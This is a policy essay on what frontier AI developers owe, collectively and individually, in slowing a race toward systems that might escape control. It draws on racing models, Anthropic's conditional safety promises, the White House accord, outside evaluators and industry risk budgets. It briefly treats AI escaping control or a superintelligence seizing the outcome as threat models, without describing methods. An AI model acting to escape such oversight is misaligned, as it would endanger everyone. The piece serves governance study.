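A risk of human extinction would be much harder to offset than a risk of cyberattacks. It is a better candidate in one respect, because everyone shares it, so the spending would protect the same people the product endangers. But testers can try to hack into a waterworks before and after a repair, and nobody has a comparable test of whether a research grant has cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. A developer that added 1 percentage point and relied on that grant to remove it would be risking everyone's lives on an estimate it couldn't check.

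## What frontier developers owe as a group, and what each owes when others do not comply

The three developers who create an 89.28% risk of catastrophe can't prove that any spending would offset it, but they could stop building the dangerous systems. The risk falls by 2.88 percentage points if one of them stops and by 89.28 if all three do. An obligation based on what each developer can achieve alone will therefore require very little of them.

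That gap doesn't prove that developers have a group obligation. The world's left-handed people could also do a great deal together, but nobody thinks they are obligated to do it. The case for a group obligation depends on how the contributions combine, who the contributors are, how they react to each other, whether they can coordinate, and whether anyone can repair the harm afterwards.

### When to set an obligation for the group

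When contributions overlap, or tend to fail together, each contributor can truthfully say that stopping alone would change little. Setting the obligation for the group removes that excuse. But small, independent risks hardly overlap, so we can tell each developer to reduce its own. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice hurts its own users, and its developer can fix the problem without consulting anyone. Overlap is a serious problem when criminals can use whichever model will help them, when systems share a design flaw, or when the first superintelligence decides the outcome for everyone.

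A group obligation is also easier to assign when the contributors are few and known, because they can watch each other in a way that millions of motorists can't. AI development meets this condition fairly well for now, at least within one country. The six companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026 included most of the best-known American developers, but no Chinese ones. The list of leading developers will change, though, and a rule written for today's might not cover later ones.

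Developers also react to each other. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three identical labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. A lab that delays by a month loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because later money is worth less, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning get worse. Its delay removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would cut the hazard (roughly the chance of catastrophe, when that chance is small) by at least 3 × 2.75, or 8.25 points. If a common rule made them all wait, nobody's odds would change, and a cut of 0.25 points would be enough. In general, the smallest worthwhile cut is

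- *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* for a lab deciding alone
- *r* for all the labs deciding together

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. Between those two figures lie all the delays that would benefit the labs jointly but that none of them would choose alone. The calculation leaves out both what the public would lose in a catastrophe and what it would lose by waiting for better AI.

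Marginal accounting can include rivals' responses in a lab's counterfactual contribution, but forecasting those responses well is enough only if there is a single outcome to forecast. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-maximising firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. When the risk of disaster is low, both race. When it is high, both slow down out of self-interest. In between, racing and slowing down are both stable, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to expect. The firms might resolve this by talking to each other, but not by forecasting better.

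The group must also be able to coordinate, since nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But a group that never tries can always say that coordination looks impossible, so the difficulty doesn't excuse it from trying. AI developers face real obstacles, including antitrust law and secrecy. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, warns that American antitrust law might treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Fudenberg and Koh find that slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

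If a harm can be repaired, we can often let each firm act freely and make it pay afterwards. Compensation can't help victims who are all dead, so the obligation has to apply before the harm occurs. The best objection is that delay also does irreversible harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Many people might die because of a one-year slowdown. That is a strong reason to keep any delay as short as possible, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the people those cures could save.

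By these tests, a group obligation makes sense for how fast developers build systems that might escape control, and for how well they protect models that criminals could use interchangeably. It makes much less sense for electricity bills or bad medical advice.

### Whom the experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI in late 2025. It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts gave the most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. They judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable.

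The study defines responsibility in terms of who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would allow the harm. A single developer could use the replacement argument to dispute that its own failure would allow the harm. But the experts rated developers as a category, and nobody can replace the whole category. Their answers are therefore good evidence that experts expect the industry to act, but weaker evidence about what one company owes when the others won't.

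Competition between developers, or between states, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, defined broadly as either a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, their estimate fell below 10%, while the estimate for dangerous capabilities stayed above 10%. These are opinions, but they suggest that experts think people can do something about the race.

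### Organising the group

Suppose a fallen tree has pinned a cyclist to the road, and it would take all four strangers standing nearby to lift it. The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues that only an agent can have a duty, and that the four strangers are not yet an agent. In her view, each instead has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can lift the tree. Anne Schwenkenbecher thinks the four can already hold the duty jointly, without first becoming an organisation, if each can see that they ought to lift the tree together.

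They disagree about who has failed if the cyclist dies, but they would give a bystander much the same advice, which is to call the others over, say he is ready to lift, and take hold of the tree when they do. The equivalent for a developer would be to state the terms on which it would slow down, let inspectors check that it has, and ask the government to remove the legal obstacles. A developer that only says it would welcome coordination is like a bystander who says he would be happy to help but does nothing.

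### A developer that refuses its share

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each add 4 points of risk, and the risks simply add up to 12. The public should have to bear at most 6, so each developer's fair share is a cut of 2 points. Developers take the cheapest measures first, so the first point costs a developer $1 billion to remove, the second $2 billion and the third $4 billion. A and B do their share, but C refuses.

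| | A's risk | B's risk | C's risk | Total risk | A and B each pay | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three comply | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| C defaults | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | $3 billion | $0 |
| A and B take up the slack | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | $7 billion | $0 |

The philosopher Liam Murphy would limit what A and B owe to $3 billion each. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he argues that morality can't require people to sacrifice more for others than they would have to if everyone did their part. David Miller, in his essay "Taking Up the Slack?" (2011), also thinks that justice doesn't require people who have done their share to do other people's, though they may have other reasons to help.

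Garrett Cullity has argued against this use of fairness as a limit on helping. If you and another bystander agree to save one drowning child each, and the other bystander walks off, you can't leave the second child in the water on the grounds that he wasn't yours to save. It's unfair that you have to go in twice, but your complaint is against the bystander who left, not the child.

The case for doing more seems even stronger for A and B. Murphy was writing about beneficence, which means helping people with problems the helper may not have caused. When A removes a third point, it reduces the risk from its own products. A was entitled to impose 2 points only because the total would have been tolerable, and the total is now 8. Murphy's limit better fits a demand that A pay to protect the public from C's products.

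A and B could also pay C's $3 billion for it. That would cost them $1.5 billion each, far less than the extra $4 billion each would spend taking up the slack. They might even do it out of self-interest, since, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out, one AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, could devastate the whole industry. But paying C would reward it for refusing, as paying Ned rewards him for threatening to take his boat out, and B might refuse too the next year. A law that made C pay for its own cuts would be fairer and cheaper.

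C's refusal doesn't entitle A to do less than its share, because the total would rise to 10 if A went back to 4 points. The exception is a measure that works only if everyone adopts it, like the lift that needs four people on the platform. If C will certainly refuse, A shouldn't spend $3 billion on a measure that can't work without C. It should stay ready to join and work to get C to join too.

### If one firm stops alone

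Anthropic objects to stopping alone, arguing that the least careful firms would then set the pace. Gan's model gives a rough test of this. At first, each lab puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its share to 0.06%, the best level for all three labs jointly, its rivals cut theirs to 35%, and the chance falls to 57%. If all three cut their shares to 0.06%, it falls to 6%. So one lab stopping almost completely achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would.

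Most of that improvement doesn't depend on the rivals. If they had stayed at 50%, the chance would still have fallen to about 61%, because the risk from one lab would have nearly disappeared. Whether rivals slow down depends on the size of the prize. With three labs and a modest cut, they slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is worth less.

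These numbers illustrate a scenario and don't estimate the real risk. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The labs in the model are identical, so it can't show what happens when the one that stops is the most careful. The model also adds the labs' hazards together, whereas in the example where the first superintelligence decides everything, one developer's exit removes only 2.88 points. The objection to stopping alone is therefore weak where dangers add up and much stronger where they overlap.

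A firm also has options between racing and shutting down. If it is six months ahead, it can wait six months without letting a careless rival overtake it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the firms restrain themselves, the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The follower goes as fast as it can. So a leader can't use the rival behind it as a reason never to pause. Pausing would lose it some sales, and perhaps some safety research that depends on having the best model. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes Amodei to concede that a company can set an example from second place.

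### Promises with and without conditions

A developer can restrain itself whatever others do, promise to restrain itself if they do, or campaign for a law that binds everyone. Unconditional restraint is the easiest to check, and it works well for safeguards that reduce the risks a firm creates independently of others. But it is also the option where a firm can lose the most if rivals take advantage of its restraint.

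Conditional promises are meant to solve that problem. Appendix A of the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy contains three. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay as long as necessary, until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
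- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first promise is close to what Fudenberg and Koh's leader does, and it answers much of the objection to stopping alone. The second is weaker than it looks, because it no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. If five competitors each have an independent 80% chance of being demonstrably careful, the chance that all five are is only 33%. If four are careful and a careless fifth is close behind, neither of the promises to delay applies, yet this is when a firm most needs to know what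 it owes. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it could also promise to match the careful firms on any safeguard that works without the careless one.

Conditional promises can also leave every firm waiting. If firm A promises to slow down once firm B does, and B promises to slow down once A does, both can keep their promises without ever slowing down. An agreement that takes effect once a fixed number of firms have signed would avoid this, but the firms would need reliable evidence about each other and probably the government's permission.

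Campaigning for a law costs a developer much less than slowing down, so it is the easiest of the three to do insincerely. A developer still owes it, because only a binding rule makes C pay for its own cuts. Anthropic has called for binding audits of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A good test of sincerity is whether a company supports a specific bill that would cost it more than its rivals. Until such a law passes, campaigning doesn't reduce the risk from models the company already runs, so it can't replace the company's own fair share.

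### What the developers had done by December 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research, but didn't call for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, more than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement's main claim was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet.

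This is a reasonable first step towards organising the group, but the signatories disagreed about the next one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because having a plan seemed better than panicking. The signatories signed as individuals, so their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

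Amodei went further on 12 September. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he proposed that each frontier company give independent evaluators continuing access to its work, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked development, and that democratic governments seek cooperation with authoritarian ones. Altman agreed that frontier development needed to be paced and said OpenAI would also take in evaluators, with the same access as employees, but he did not match the proposal to limit development. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

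Evaluators could still be very useful for coordination, because they might supply the strong evidence about competitors that Appendix A requires. That depends on what they are allowed to tell others. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would get or whom they would report to. OpenAI was still finalising its contracts and had just fired three employees, two of whom believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

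On 29 September, Trump and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Gan argues that it won't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and leaves each company with as much to gain from hurrying as before. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish their audits, so a developer may not learn whether its rivals are careful.

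The audits could still make individual models safer. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, even though the labs respond by racing harder. But the science behind real audits is immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very hard to learn anything from test results beyond the specific settings of the test.

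Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects instead that the industry shouldn't police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Suspicion is fair, since a rule that froze every company in its current position would suit the leader. Whether the suspicion is justified depends on the details of the proposal, because a rule that made the leader wait while others caught up would work against its interests.

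In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. Mowshowitz, responding on 2 December, wrote that Amodei presented his five main elements as a minimum and opposed broad pre-emption of state laws. He also complained that Anthropic was still racing to build superintelligence in order to set a good example, which encourages other companies to copy both the example and the racing. Nearly five months after the employees' statement, no pledge by OpenAI, Anthropic or the accord's signatories had set a common limit on speed.

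### A budget for risk

According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project suggests setting such a limit indirectly, by capping the existential risk that each frontier company may create in a month, for example at 1%. Outside assessors would estimate the risk. A company near its cap would have to slow down or become safer, whatever its rivals were doing. In the group's worked example, this kind of regime lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

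If each company has its own risk cap, the industry's total risk still grows with the number of companies. If three companies each use their full 1% every month and the risks are independent, the chance of a catastrophe over a year is about 30%. With five companies it is about 45%. A shared budget of 1% a month for the whole industry would hold the yearly figure to about 11%, however many companies there were. That is still alarmingly high, but someone would have to choose that level of risk deliberately. Each new entrant would also leave less of the budget for the others, so established companies would have a reason to report cheats, but also a reason to keep newcomers out.

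AI companies shouldn't decide for themselves how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in American aviation, whereas AI companies set their own thresholds and apply them differently. An AI regulator would have a harder job, because aviation regulators can count crashes, while it would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

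The regulator also couldn't promise both a cap on risk and an end date for the slowdown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows that it could guarantee both only if it knew the minimum progress a month of safety research would make. If the research falls short of that minimum, the regulator has to extend the slowdown or let the companies exceed the cap.
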